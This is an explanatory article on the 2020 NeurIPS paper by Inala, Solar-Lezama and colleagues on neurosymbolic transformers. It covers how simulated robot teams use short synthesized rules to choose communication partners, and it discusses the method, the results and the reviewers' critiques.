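# Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication: The 2020 Paper by Inala, Solar-Lezama and Colleagues

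## The task: choosing which agents should exchange information

*Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, by Inala, Yang and colleagues (2020), is a machine learning paper on how a team of simulated robots can learn which of its members should exchange information. Each robot uses a few short, readable rules to pick the teammates it will hear from, and a neural network writes the messages and chooses the movements. The paper aims to limit communication because real radio links have limited bandwidth. If every robot sends a message to every other, a team of ten exchanges 90 messages at each time step, and a team of a hundred exchanges 9,900.

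Eight people wrote the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Jeevana Priya Inala and Yichen Yang, both at MIT, contributed equally and are listed first. Yewen Pu, Martin Rinard and Armando Solar-Lezama were also at MIT, and James Paulos, Osbert Bastani and Vijay Kumar were at the University of Pennsylvania. Solar-Lezama, listed last, was Inala's doctoral adviser, and neurosymbolic transformers are one of the two kinds of model in Inala's thesis, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Robust and Reliable Intelligent Systems* (2022). The idea of writing the communication rules as programs seems to have come from Inala, who describes in a *Research Statement* having proposed it in collaboration with the MIT and Pennsylvania researchers. But it also falls within Solar-Lezama's field, since he heads the Computer Assisted Programming Group, which works on program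 synthesis, according to his MIT profile.

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a stated goal. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, stresses that the user sets requirements on what the program should do and what form it may take. Ordinary machine learning also looks for a function that fits data, but within one tightly prescribed class, such as neural networks, and with an algorithm made for that class.

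An agent, here a single robot, has a policy, which is the rule or network it uses to turn its information into a decision. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly in its environment and receives rewards that depend on its actions. It learns a policy that maximizes its total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less, as Wittner (2026) explains in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The neural network in the paper is a transformer, the type of network used in today's chatbots. Its central operation is attention, in which the network gives each incoming message a weight, makes the weights sum to one, and uses the weighted sum of the messages.

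### What an agent sees and what it must be told

Two groups of robots start at opposite ends of a field and have to swap sides, so their paths cross in the middle. Each robot has to avoid the teammate right next to it, which is moving the same way. It also has to work out with the oncoming group who goes around whom while that group is still far off. It can do this with almost any member of the other group, since they all start close together and head for nearby goals. In the example that Inala and colleagues draw, agent 0 hears from agent 1 in its own group and agent 19 in the other, and these two messages are enough.

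Each robot can see where the others are, roughly. Agent $i$'s observation of agent $j$ is

$$o^{i,j} = x^j - x^i + \epsilon^{i,j},$$

the position of $j$ relative to $i$, plus random noise that stands for the errors of a real sensor. What no robot can see is where another one is going. Goals and planned movements are internal, and a robot learns of them only if a message carries them.

An agent also uses the positions to decide whom to ask. Without $o^{i,j}$, agent $i$ cannot tell the others apart. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published alongside the paper, Reviewer 4 called it "a very strong assumption" that every agent observes every other one, in work meant to save bandwidth.

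In the published paper, Inala and colleagues assume that the positions come from a camera or from LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, so they require no communication. If some agents are out of range, the input could include a mask that marks their data as missing, or it could replace an absent agent's current position with the last message from that agent or the last sighting of it. Reviewer 4 accepted the authors' response and raised the paper's score by a point.

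That addresses the bandwidth complaint. It is a weaker answer to the concern about harder environments, because the agents received noisy positions for the whole team in every experiment, and the masks and substitutes were suggested but not tested. The paper also does not discuss how a robot that spots a neighbor through a camera would learn that neighbor's network address, which it needs before it can request information.

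### One time step

Formally, the task is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. This means that $N$ agents act in a shared world, each agent sees only part of it, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. Agent $i$ has a state $s^i$, which in the crossing task holds its position and its goal. All the agents run copies of one policy, which has three parts that run in sequence.

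1. **Choose whom to hear.** The communication policy $\pi^C$ takes the agent's state and its observations of all the others, and outputs $K$ agents from whom to request information. The choices of the whole team form the communication graph, a record of who receives messages from whom at that step.
2. **Exchange messages.** The message policy $\pi^M$ computes what agent $j$ would send to agent $i$ from $j$'s own state and $j$'s view of $i$. The message can therefore differ from one recipient to the next. Agent $i$ receives the $K$ messages it requested and no others.
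3. **Act.** The action policy $\pi^A$ takes the agent's state, its observations and the messages, and outputs a movement.

The environment then advances one step and the cycle repeats. During training, the learning algorithm can use information about the whole team. Once the robots are running, each needs only its own state, its observations and the messages it receives, so no central computer has to direct them.

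### The objective

The authors want a policy $\pi$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[D], \qquad R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T, \qquad D = d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_T.$$

The first term is the expected reward over a run of $T$ steps, where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second term penalizes communication. It is the undiscounted sum, over all steps, of the busiest agent's message load, $d_t = \max_i \deg(i; c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the communication graph at step $t$. The weight $\lambda$ is how much reward the designer would give up to reduce the busiest agent's load by one message for one step.

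An agent's load, or degree, is the number of messages it receives (its in-degree) plus the number it sends (its out-degree). Counting both, and looking only at the busiest agent, reveals overloads that the total number of messages and the in-degrees can miss. If ten robots each listen to two others, twenty messages travel at every step. When the requests spread evenly, each robot receives two messages and sends two, and the maximum degree is 4. When all the others pick the same robot as one of their two sources, that robot receives two messages and sends nine, and the maximum is 11. One radio then carries nearly three times the load, although the total and every robot's in-degree are unchanged.

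Such pile-ups are likely here because all the robots run the same policy and nearby robots see almost the same scene, so a fixed rule tends to make them choose the same source. Once the designer has set $K$, no agent receives more than $K$ messages, but the number an agent sends can still grow too large.

The maximum degree is a reasonable proxy for bandwidth when each robot has its own limited link. If the whole team took turns on one shared radio channel, the total number of messages would matter more, and Inala and colleagues say their method can handle that measure too. The count includes only the messages that answer requests, not the requests themselves.

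This second term also makes the problem hard. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the result and adjusts the weights accordingly. But the maximum degree is a whole number, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same and occasionally makes it jump. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow.

### The options in 2020

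The oldest approach was to let every agent communicate with every other. In CommNet, the design from *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), each agent learns what to put in a vector of numbers, broadcasts it, and receives the average of what the others sent. Zhu, Dastani and Wang note in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) that averaging treats every teammate as equally important. Inala and colleagues object to unrestricted communication because of the bandwidth it requires and because policies trained this way can generalize poorly. Still, Wittner reviewed 29 publications and found that fully connected teams consistently beat teams that do not communicate, although overhead becomes a problem as the team grows.

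A less demanding option is to fix the graph by hand, usually by distance. Khan, Tolstaya and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Policy Gradients for Large Scale Robot Control*, connected each robot to a fixed number of its nearest neighbors, such as three or four. Kumar also co-wrote that paper. Policies trained on three robots could control more than a hundred without further training. But Khan and colleagues state that they do not design whom each robot should talk to, and that choice is central when two groups must cross. At the start, all of a robot's nearest neighbors belong to its own group. Information can pass from neighbor to neighbor, but if no link joins the two groups, a robot cannot learn about a distant robot in the other group that may be directly in its path.

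Attention seems like a natural solution because it lets an agent learn which messages are relevant. In *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), every message includes a signature, a short vector that encodes what sort of agent the message is for. The receiver multiplies its own query vector by each signature to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. In one test, agents that had to find a red patch shifted their attention to a teammate that had just been standing on red.

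This attention is soft, however. Softmax makes some weights very small but never exactly zero, and the receiver can't compute a weight until the signature arrives with the message. Every agent therefore still broadcasts to every other, and Zhu and colleagues classify TarMAC as full communication, along with CommNet. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later attempt to reduce this traffic, had to substitute a vector of zeros for each missing message because both designs require a message from every agent. To save bandwidth, an agent needs hard attention, which gives a weight of exactly zero to every agent it has not selected, so those agents need not send it messages.

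The remaining option is to treat communication as one more action and learn it with reinforcement learning. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) gave each agent a gate that, when open, adds its message to the average that all the others receive. The agent chooses at each step whether to open the gate. In a competitive hunting game, the predators learned to stop talking once they had reached the prey. When the predators were cooperating, the gate stayed open almost all the time, which is unsurprising because training did not penalize messages. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing it open in such tasks. A gate of this kind would therefore do little to reduce communication in a team like the one in the crossing example. It also controls only when an agent talks, not with whom, which is what Inala and colleagues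 want to decide.

Zhu and colleagues' survey describes several other systems that reduce communication, including three that Inala and colleagues do not discuss. ATOC forms small groups of nearby agents when a gate triggers it. SchedNet lets only a limited number of agents broadcast at a time. GA-Comm goes furthest, learning a graph of which pairs may communicate, although a central unit has to pass the messages along. None of the three, at least as the survey describes them, is designed to reduce the load on the busiest agent.

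Reviewer 1 asked whether reinforcement learning could also choose the partners, since deciding which agent to contact is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Inala and colleagues agreed that it can be set up that way, but they got poor results when they tried it, which they attribute to the number of choices. Each agent makes a yes-or-no decision about each of the $N-1$ others, which gives $2^{N-1}$ combinations, or 512 for ten agents. The agents choose at the same time, and how good one agent's choice is depends on what the others choose, so the choices have to be considered together. The team has $2^{N(N-1)}$ combinations, or $2^{90}$ (about $10^{27}$) for ten agents. Even if each agent must choose exactly two partners, which leaves it 36 options, the team still has more than $10^{15}$ combinations at every time step.

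Trial and error will not get far in a space like that without guidance. To guide the search, Inala and colleagues first train a transformer that uses messages from every agent, then look for short rules that imitate it with far fewer messages.

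## Building the policy: train a transformer, search for rules, retrain

### Step 1: the teacher

The teacher policy, which Inala and colleagues call the oracle, is trained to maximize reward alone, with no penalty for communication. Every agent receives messages from every other agent. The rules must later reproduce how this well-informed team moves, using far less information.

The teacher consists of four networks, and all the agents share the same copies.

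| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query | agent $i$'s state $s^i$ | a vector $q^i$ |
| Key | $s^i$ and $i$'s observation of $j$, $o^{i,j}$ | a vector $k^{i,j}$ |
| Message | the sender's state $s^j$ and its observation of $i$, $o^{j,i}$ | the message $m^{j \to i}$ |
| Output | $s^i$ and the weighted sum of the messages | $i$'s movement $a^i$ |

To decide how much weight to give $j$'s message, agent $i$ takes the dot product of its query and the key for $j$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A softmax turns these scores into weights:

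$$\alpha^{j \to i} = \frac{\exp\left(\langle q^i, k^{i,j}\rangle / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp\left(\langle q^i, k^{i,l}\rangle / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad a^i = \pi^O\Big(s^i, \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha^{j \to i} m^{j \to i}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$.

In the teacher, agent $i$ computes both the query and the key from its own state and what it sees of agent $j$. It can therefore calculate the weight of $j$'s message before $j$ sends anything, whereas a TarMAC agent has to wait for the sender's signature. Calculating the weight this early makes the rest of the method possible, because a rule that uses the same inputs has a fair chance of picking out the useful senders in advance.

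All four networks are differentiable, so any reinforcement learning algorithm could train them. Inala and colleagues use one that assumes known, differentiable equations for how the agents move and how the reward depends on their positions. The algorithm can then trace how a small change in a network weight affects an agent's movement, all the agents' later positions and finally the total reward. Reinforcement learning without these equations has to estimate the same effect by trial and error. The equations are easy to obtain for simulated points on a plane but harder for real drones in wind. Training takes 10,000 rollouts, or simulated runs of the task.

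### Step 2: a small language for rules

A programmatic communication policy is a set of $K$ rules, each of which selects one agent to hear from, so the limit of $K$ messages holds whatever the rules are. In the conference poster *Neurosymbolic learning for Robust Robots*, Inala lists the ease of making programs obey combinatorial constraints like this one among their advantages over neural networks.

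Each rule starts from a list $\ell$ with one entry for every agent $j$, which holds the chooser's own state, its observation of $j$, and $j$'s number. The language allows two kinds of rule:

$$R ::= \text{argmax}(\text{map}(F, \text{filter}(B, \ell))) \;\mid\; \text{random}(\text{filter}(B, \ell)).$$

Both kinds of rule are evaluated from the inside out, starting with filter, which keeps only the agents that meet condition $B$. In a rule of the first kind, map then scores each remaining agent with the function $F$, and argmax picks the agent with the highest score. A rule of the second kind instead picks one of the remaining agents uniformly at random.

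The score is always a weighted sum of features, $F = \langle w, \phi(s^i, o^{i,j}) \rangle$, and the basic condition checks that such a sum is at least zero. Conditions can be joined with "and" and "or." The features $\phi$ include the length and angle of every vector in the state and the observation, so a rule can use another agent's distance and direction. A second version adds products of the coordinates in the state with those in the observation, such as $x_s x_o$ and $y_s y_o$. These two add up to a dot product, which is positive when the two vectors point in roughly the same direction. A rule with these features can therefore relate another agent's position to, for example, the position of the chooser's goal.

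Inala and colleagues build their rules from list operations rather than using a decision tree, a more familiar kind of readable policy, because choosing a partner requires comparing agents with one another, as in "the nearest agent in my direction of travel." List operations offer a natural way to express "nearest," which a decision tree lacks because each of its yes-or-no tests applies to one agent at a time.

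Reviewer 1 called the rules "very ad hoc" and manually picked, and thought it misleading to call two of them a program. The first criticism is partly mistaken, because the search chooses the kind of each rule, its condition, its score and all its numbers. People did choose the language, the features and the size limits, drawing on knowledge of what matters in navigation. As for the second, the rules have no loops or variables of the sort a programmer would write, but they do use filter and map, which are standard operations in many programming languages.

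### The program for two crossing groups

For the two groups that swap sides, the search found this program:

$$\text{argmax}(\text{map}(-d^{i,j}, \text{filter}(\theta^{i,j} \geq -1.85, \ell))), \qquad \text{random}(\text{filter}(d^{i,j} \geq 3.41, \ell)),$$

where $d^{i,j}$ is the distance from agent $i$ to agent $j$ and $\theta^{i,j}$ is the angle between them.

The first rule means "listen to the nearest agent outside a certain range of directions." The score is minus the distance, so the closest agent has the highest score. The list includes the chooser itself, at distance zero, but Inala and colleagues specify that it doesn't count. Angles run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ radians, and $-1.85$ radians is about $-106$ degrees, so the filter excludes agents in a wedge of about 74 degrees.

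Inala and colleagues do not explain the wedge, and it is hard to interpret. If angles run counterclockwise from the rightward direction, as is usual, the wedge lies behind and to one side of a robot crossing from left to right, but ahead and to one side of a robot coming the other way. The search may have settled on its angles by chance.

The second rule means "listen to a random agent at least 3.41 units away." Its purpose is to contact the other group, though it refers only to distance. This is enough at the start, when an agent's own group is close by and the other group is far away. When the groups meet in the middle, the second rule can no longer select oncoming agents that come within 3.41 units, but the first rule can select one of them if it is the nearest agent.

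### Why one of the rules is random

The second rule could have selected the farthest agent instead of a random one, but then the members of a group would probably all send their requests to the same distant agent. They could avoid this by agreeing on who asks whom, but that would also require communication.

Random choice spreads the requests without any agreement between agents. Suppose ten agents in one group each need a message from any of the ten agents in the other. If they all ask the same one, it sends ten messages. If each picks one at random, the busiest sends about 2.75 on average. Perfect coordination would bring this down to one, but random choice still removes most of the overload. It also works for larger teams. With a hundred agents in each group, the busiest would send a little over four messages on average, compared with a hundred if everyone asked the same one.

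Randomness matters less for the nearest-agent rule, because different robots usually have different nearest neighbors. Ignoring the wedge, a robot on a flat field can be the nearest neighbor of at most six others, which limits how many can pick the same one.

### Combining the rules with the network

The rules only select senders. The teacher's networks do the rest, which includes deciding how much each selected message counts. Let $S_i$ be the set of agents that the program selects for agent $i$, and let $Z$ be the total weight that the teacher gives them:

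$$Z = \sum_{l \in S_i} \alpha^{l \to i}.$$

The new weight of agent $j$'s message is $\alpha^{j \to i}$ divided by $Z$ if $j$ belongs to $S_i$, and zero otherwise.

The program acts as a mask that sets the weight of every unselected agent to zero. Dividing by $Z$ makes the remaining weights sum to one again.

Suppose the teacher gives four agents weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the rules select only the second and the fourth. Then $Z = 0.35$, and the new weights are $0.3/0.35 \approx 0.857$ and $0.05/0.35 \approx 0.143$. The second agent's message counts for nearly three times as much as before, and the first agent's message, which the teacher weighted most heavily, doesn't have to be sent. Leaving it out could do harm if the first agent knew something that the second did not.

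### Searching for the rules

The search rewards programs that keep the team moving as the teacher would while reducing the load on the busiest agent. It looks for the program $P$ that maximizes

$$\tilde{J}(P) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert a_t - a_t^P \rVert_1\right] - \tilde{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max_{i} \deg(i; c_t^P)\right].$$

In the first term, $a_t$ is the action the teacher took at step $t$, and $a_t^P$ is the action the same networks would take if they had only the messages that $P$ selects. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two. The second term is the maximum-degree penalty from the original objective. It has its own weight, $\tilde{\lambda}$, because it now balances messages against errors in movement instead of against reward.

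This objective compares only movements, so the rules don't have to pick the agents that the teacher attends to most. This freedom is useful when, for example, the teacher spreads its attention over ten oncoming robots that carry much the same information, because a rule that picks any one of them can produce nearly the same movement.

The maximum degree has no useful gradient for gradient descent to follow, but the search doesn't need one because it only has to calculate each program's score.

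Inala and colleagues search for programs using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the space of programs by random steps and visits better programs more often. They cite *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), which used the method to look for faster machine code. For one cryptographic routine, that search found a version 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than a standard compiler's fully optimized output.

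The paper does not print the rule by which its own search accepts or rejects a step, but the general Metropolis rule works as follows. The search holds a current program $P$ and proposes a modified one, $P^*$, perhaps with a different threshold or a different condition. If proposing $P^*$ from $P$ is as likely as the reverse, the probability of moving to $P^*$ is

$$\min\left(1, \; \exp\left(\beta\,[\tilde{J}(P^*) - \tilde{J}(P)]\right)\right),$$

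where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The search always accepts an improvement. It sometimes accepts a worse program too, but the worse the program, the less often. With $\beta = 1$, it would accept a drop of one point about 37% of the time and a drop of five points less than 1% of the time.

Accepting worse programs lets the search escape local optima. Suppose the current program has two nearest-neighbor rules, and the best program would use one of them to contact a random distant agent instead. Changing that rule from argmax to random might worsen the score at first, because the filter still has the wrong threshold. A search that accepted only improvements would reject this change and might never reach the better program. The drawback is that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best program in any given number of steps.

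In *Lecture 5* of MIT CSAIL's course on program synthesis, Solar-Lezama describes the method as powerful but dependent on two design choices. The score should improve as a program gets closer to correct, and most proposals should be small changes, with an occasional large one. A simple version that only counted the examples a program got wrong did poorly against other search methods, possibly because an almost correct program could score as badly as one that was far from correct.

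The objective suits the search because a small error in a rule lowers the score only a little. For example, a threshold that is slightly off changes a few choices of partner, which slightly alters some movements. The choice of neighbor programs is harder to judge, since Inala and colleagues say only that they use a "standard choice of neighbor programs."

The search ran for 10,000 steps. Inala and colleagues tried programs of 2, 3, 4 and 5 rules, with penalty weights $\tilde{\lambda}$ of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and both versions of the features, and limited the conditions to a depth of 2, which keeps them short. They chose among these settings by performance on a separate set of rollouts, and when two did about equally well they took the one with less communication. (The appendix says that they chose the settings with the "lowest cumulative reward," which must mean the lowest loss.)

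This kind of search was only practical with a small language, which also keeps the resulting rules short enough to read. Searches can now handle much larger programs. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, a 2026 paper on moving many agents without collisions, uses AI coding agents to search over whole planners and schedulers written as ordinary code.

### Scoring programs on stored rollouts

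The search scores one candidate program at each of its 10,000 steps. Running every candidate in the simulator would be slow because, at 300 rollouts each, the search would need three million rollouts, whereas training the teacher took only 10,000.

Inala and colleagues avoid running a new simulation for each candidate by running the teacher 300 times and storing the agents' states, observations, attention weights and movements at every step. To score a candidate, the algorithm works out which agents the candidate would have selected in each stored situation, masks the stored weights accordingly, and computes the resulting movement. It then compares that movement with the stored one. The computer can process all the time steps together because no step depends on the result of the one before.

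The weakness is that the stored situations are all ones the teacher got into. A robot with only two messages will sometimes move a little differently than the teacher would, and these deviations can add up from step to step. The robot might end up closer to the oncoming group than the teacher ever came, in a situation where the search never scored the rules. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift.

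Inala and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue from their good results that the gain in speed far outweighs it. Reviewer 4 asked what evidence supported this, and suggested that comparing versions with and without retraining might provide it. That comparison can show that the finished policy works despite the shift, but not how much better the rules would have been if the search had scored them on their own rollouts, because both versions use rules found on the teacher's rollouts.

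### Step 3: retraining under hard attention

The agents could already run with the new rules, but their networks were trained on a weighted sum of messages from everyone. The rules mask out all but two or three of those messages, so the output network receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Each message may also contain too little information. During training, a message could carry a small part of the picture because the sum filled in the rest, but it needs to contain more when an agent hears only two or three others.

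Inala and colleagues therefore train the networks again as before, but with the hard attention weights in place of the soft ones. This takes 1,000 rollouts, a tenth as many as the original training. Gradient descent works again because the program is now fixed. Retraining cannot change the rules for who talks to whom, only what the messages contain, how the selected messages are weighted and how the agents respond. It also reduces some of the distribution shift, since the agents now act under the program's rules and the networks learn from the situations that result. Although the paper describes the two policies as learned jointly, the three steps run once, in order, and the search is not repeated with the improved networks.

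Retraining was not guaranteed to recover the performance lost to the mask. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) studied policies that start as a soft blend of many possible programs and are then cut down to one. In a simulated control task, performance dropped sharply at the cut and never recovered, even though training continued for as long after the cut as before it. The remaining program had lost too many branches to express a good policy. They address this by gradually pushing the blend toward a single program during training, so that little is left to cut.

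The neurosymbolic transformer also switches from soft to hard attention, but it keeps more capacity to compensate for the change. Only the choice of partners becomes a short program, while the networks that write messages and choose movements keep their full capacity. However, if the rules leave out an agent whose information no other agent has, retraining cannot recover that information within that time step.

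### Several rounds of messages

With one round of messages per time step, an agent gets only the information its chosen partners already have. A second round lets those partners pass on what they received in the first, so an agent can get information about a third robot without contacting it. After the first round, an additional network combines agent $i$'s state $s^i$ with the weighted sum of the messages it received into a vector $h^i$. Agent $i$ then computes its second message from $h^i$ instead of $s^i$.

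The second round has its own queries and keys, but these still depend only on the agent's original state and observations. An agent can therefore pass on information it received in the first round, but it cannot use that information to decide which agents to ask in the second.

Each round also gets its own program, and the algorithm synthesizes these programs separately. While it searches for one round's rules, the other round keeps the teacher's soft attention. This keeps each search as small as before, but the algorithm scores each set of rules as if the other round still delivered everyone's messages. A rule that drops an important sender in round one may look harmless because round two makes up for it, and round one may hide a bad rule in round two in the same way. The two programs don't run together until the algorithm combines them, and by then only the networks can still adapt.

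## Testing the policy: reward, communication load and comparisons

Inala and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on three tasks. In two of them, groups of robots travel to assigned goals, as in the crossing example. In the third, the robots have to divide the goals among themselves.

### The tasks

In random-cross, up to four groups start at the left, right, top and bottom of a field, and each heads for the opposite side. Each group appears independently with probability 0.33. Among runs with at least one group, about half have only one, and only about 1.5% have all four. An agent therefore has to find out which other groups are present before it can pick the best path.

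In random-grid, three groups start side by side in the middle row of a three-by-three grid of boxes. Each group's goal is a randomly chosen box next to its starting box. A neighboring group may be in the way of one goal but not another, so an agent has to choose which agents to communicate with based on its goal.

Both tasks use the same reward at each step:

$$r = -\sum_{i} \lVert x^i - g^i \rVert_2 \; - \sum_{i \neq j} \max\left\{ p_c\left(2 - \frac{\lVert x^i - x^j \rVert_2}{d_c}\right),\, 0 \right\},$$

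where $g^i$ is agent $i$'s goal, $d_c$ is the collision distance and $p_c$ sets the size of the collision penalty. The first sum charges every agent for its distance from its goal, so a detour costs reward even if the agent arrives safely. The second sum charges pairs of agents that get too close. The charge begins at twice the collision distance and rises steadily to $p_c$ at the collision distance itself, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow before anyone crashes.

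One drawback of this reward is that the loss combines slow journeys with collisions, which Inala and colleagues don't report separately. A slightly higher loss could mean that all the robots arrived a little late or that two of them collided.

The third task, unlabeled-goals, has as many goals as agents (ten in the example that the paper illustrates), and nobody assigns them. Agent $i$'s action is a set of weights $p^i_k$ over the goals, which sum to one, and the agent moves toward the weighted combination. The reward is

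$$r = \sum_{k} \max_i p^i_k - N.$$

This equals zero when every goal has an agent that puts its full weight on it, so the loss is roughly the number of unclaimed goals. The agents need messages to learn which goals the others are taking. They exchange two rounds of messages per time step in this task and one in the other tasks.

### The policies compared

| Policy | Whom an agent hears from |
|---|---|
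| Teacher | Every other agent |
| Nearest neighbors | The $k$ closest agents |
| Top-$k$ attention | The $k$ agents whose messages the teacher weights most heavily |
| Rules without retraining | The agents the program selects, with the teacher's networks unchanged |
| Neurosymbolic transformer | The agents the program selects, with retrained networks |

To make the comparison fair, Inala and colleagues gave every policy except the teacher the same limit on incoming messages, setting $k$ to the number of rules in the program. The nearest-neighbor policy is also a transformer, so it can weight its neighbors' messages. Inala and colleagues found that it did better than the graph network of Khan and colleagues when both used the same links.

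Inala, Solar-Lezama and colleagues didn't say whether they retrained the top-$k$ policy after cutting its links. If they didn't, part of any gap in loss between it and the neurosymbolic transformer may come from the latter's retraining.

### Results on the two group tasks

On random-cross and random-grid, the teacher had the lowest loss. The neurosymbolic transformer's loss was close to the teacher's, and its maximum degree was the lowest of all the policies. The nearest-neighbor policy had a higher loss than the teacher, the top-$k$ policy and the neurosymbolic transformer. The rules did not perform well without retraining. Inala and colleagues give nearly all these results as bar charts without printed values, so the order of the policies is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

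Inala and colleagues call the performance "near-optimal" in their abstract. Nobody computed the best possible performance on these tasks, so the term can only mean that the policy performed close to the teacher's level. The teacher is a trained network, and a better policy may exist.

The bars show means over 20 random seeds, and the error bars show standard deviations. Reviewer 4 objected that the policies' error bars often overlap, and doubted that the differences between them were significant. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a standard deviation measures how much individual seeds vary, while the uncertainty in a mean of 20 seeds is less than a quarter as large. If two policies' means were one standard deviation apart, their error bars would overlap heavily, but the gap would be about three times its standard error. However, Inala and colleagues report no significance tests,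 and readers can't easily run one without printed values. Overlap also doesn't show that two policies perform equally well, which is what they need to show about the loss.

### Why top-k attention overloads a few senders

When every agent receives messages from exactly $K$ others, agents also send $K$ messages on average, so the maximum out-degree is at least $K$. The policies differ in how far their maximum out-degree exceeds $K$.

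The top-$k$ policy does badly here because its rankings come from the teacher, and nothing in the teacher's training encouraged it to spread its attention. Similar agents therefore rank the same few senders highest. Inala and colleagues show this for one step near the start of a random-cross run, where the top-$k$ agents mostly attend to a small subset of the team, while the program spreads its requests more widely. They point out that using the attention scores to choose links that limit both incoming and outgoing messages would require a central computer with access to every agent's scores.

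### Why the nearest-neighbor policy takes a detour

In random-cross, the groups have to follow complicated paths around one another when all four are present, but a group on its own can go straight to its goal. Inala and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbor policy took the complicated path in both cases, while the neurosymbolic transformer switched between the two. An agent that hears only from its own group can't learn whether other groups are coming, so it always takes the path that would be safe if they were. In about half the runs, the group is alone and this detour is unnecessary.

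The explanation is right for this design, but part of the handicap comes from the output network's inputs. Every agent has noisy positions for the whole team, so in principle it could see that the field is empty. But the output network, which chooses the movement, receives only the agent's own state and the messages. A nearest-neighbor policy whose output network also received the positions might learn to go straight when nobody else is there, though it still wouldn't know where a distant group was heading. Inala and colleagues didn't test such a policy, so their result doesn't separate the value of hearing from distant agents from the value of noticing them.

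### Results on unlabeled-goals

The neurosymbolic transformer had a smaller advantage on the third task. It had a smaller maximum degree than the nearest-neighbor policy but about the same loss, and its loss was slightly higher than the teacher's. Distance is probably a good guide to which agents should communicate in this task, because an agent's main rivals for a goal are the agents near it.

Inala and colleagues also report that the loss is significantly lower than the 4.13 they measured without communication. If ten agents each committed to a goal at random, about 3.5 goals would go unclaimed on average. Agents that cannot communicate therefore do slightly worse than agents that choose at random, perhaps because neighbors favor the same nearby goals. So the task requires communication, but the result doesn't show that learned rules choose partners better than a rule based on distance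 would.

### Which parts of the method matter

In the appendix, Inala and colleagues removed the random rules from the language and searched again. On the two group tasks, the deterministic programs reached a similar loss after retraining, but the busiest sender had to send more messages. This is good evidence that randomness reduces the load, since nothing else in the method changed. On unlabeled-goals, the deterministic programs communicated less and had a higher loss. Inala and colleagues suggest that these rules did not distinguish well enough between the other agents, leaving agents with too few messages to solve the task.

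Inala and colleagues also replaced the program with a decision tree. They trained it to imitate links chosen by a central optimization problem, which they solved at each time step using the teacher's attention weights, so that no agent exceeded the limit on incoming or outgoing links. The tree's communication degree was poor on all three tasks, and they conclude that programs that operate on lists are "necessary" to reduce communication.

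The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the tree lacked random choice as well as list operations. The central solver can give two nearly identical agents different partners to balance the load, whereas a deterministic tree that uses only one agent's inputs will tend to give them the same partner. Testing a tree that picked at random among the agents it accepted would have shown how much random choice and list operations each matter.

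The last alternative chooses partners by reinforcement learning, as Reviewer 1 had suggested. Inala and colleagues tried different weights on the communication penalty, a reshaped reward, and starting from the trained teacher. The settings with the lowest loss and the lowest communication degree each did very badly on the other measure.

Inala and colleagues blame this failure on the number of possible graphs, but the approach can work on some other tasks. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on distributed computing tasks in which each agent chooses which neighbors to message and is penalized for doing so. In a large team, one agent's choice barely changes the total reward, so the total is a poor guide to whether the choice was good. Rashwan and colleagues gave each agent its own estimate of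 future reward, in which the rewards of nearby agents count for more. This raised the average reward by up to 11% compared with more standard estimates.

Their method assumes a known, fixed graph of which agents affect which. They also warn that the method may do worse when distant agents have to coordinate, as the crossing groups must. Their work therefore gives a reason to doubt the explanation Inala and colleagues give for the failure, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would succeed on the 2020 paper's tasks.

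### Failing links and the range of tasks

Reviewer 3 wanted to see the method work when messages sometimes fail to arrive. Inala and colleagues responded with a version of random-grid in which the link between any two agents has a 50% chance of failing. The neurosymbolic transformer again had a loss similar to the teacher's and a lower degree. The best program had four rules, compared with two on the original task.

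The change makes sense. If an agent requests messages from two different agents and each link fails independently half the time, it receives nothing 25% of the time. With four requests, this happens about 6% of the time, and two messages arrive on average. The designers did not need to do this calculation, because they had chosen the number of rules by performance.

It does complicate another of their claims, that policies with random rules are typically more robust because they can replace a broken link with another random one. In this test, the program compensated by requesting more messages. They did not compare random and deterministic rules under the same failures, which they would have needed to do to show that randomness also helps. Even so, the test covers a problem that researchers still often leave out. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based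 Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) reviewed twelve major methods and found that the field had yet to fully account for noisy and lost messages.

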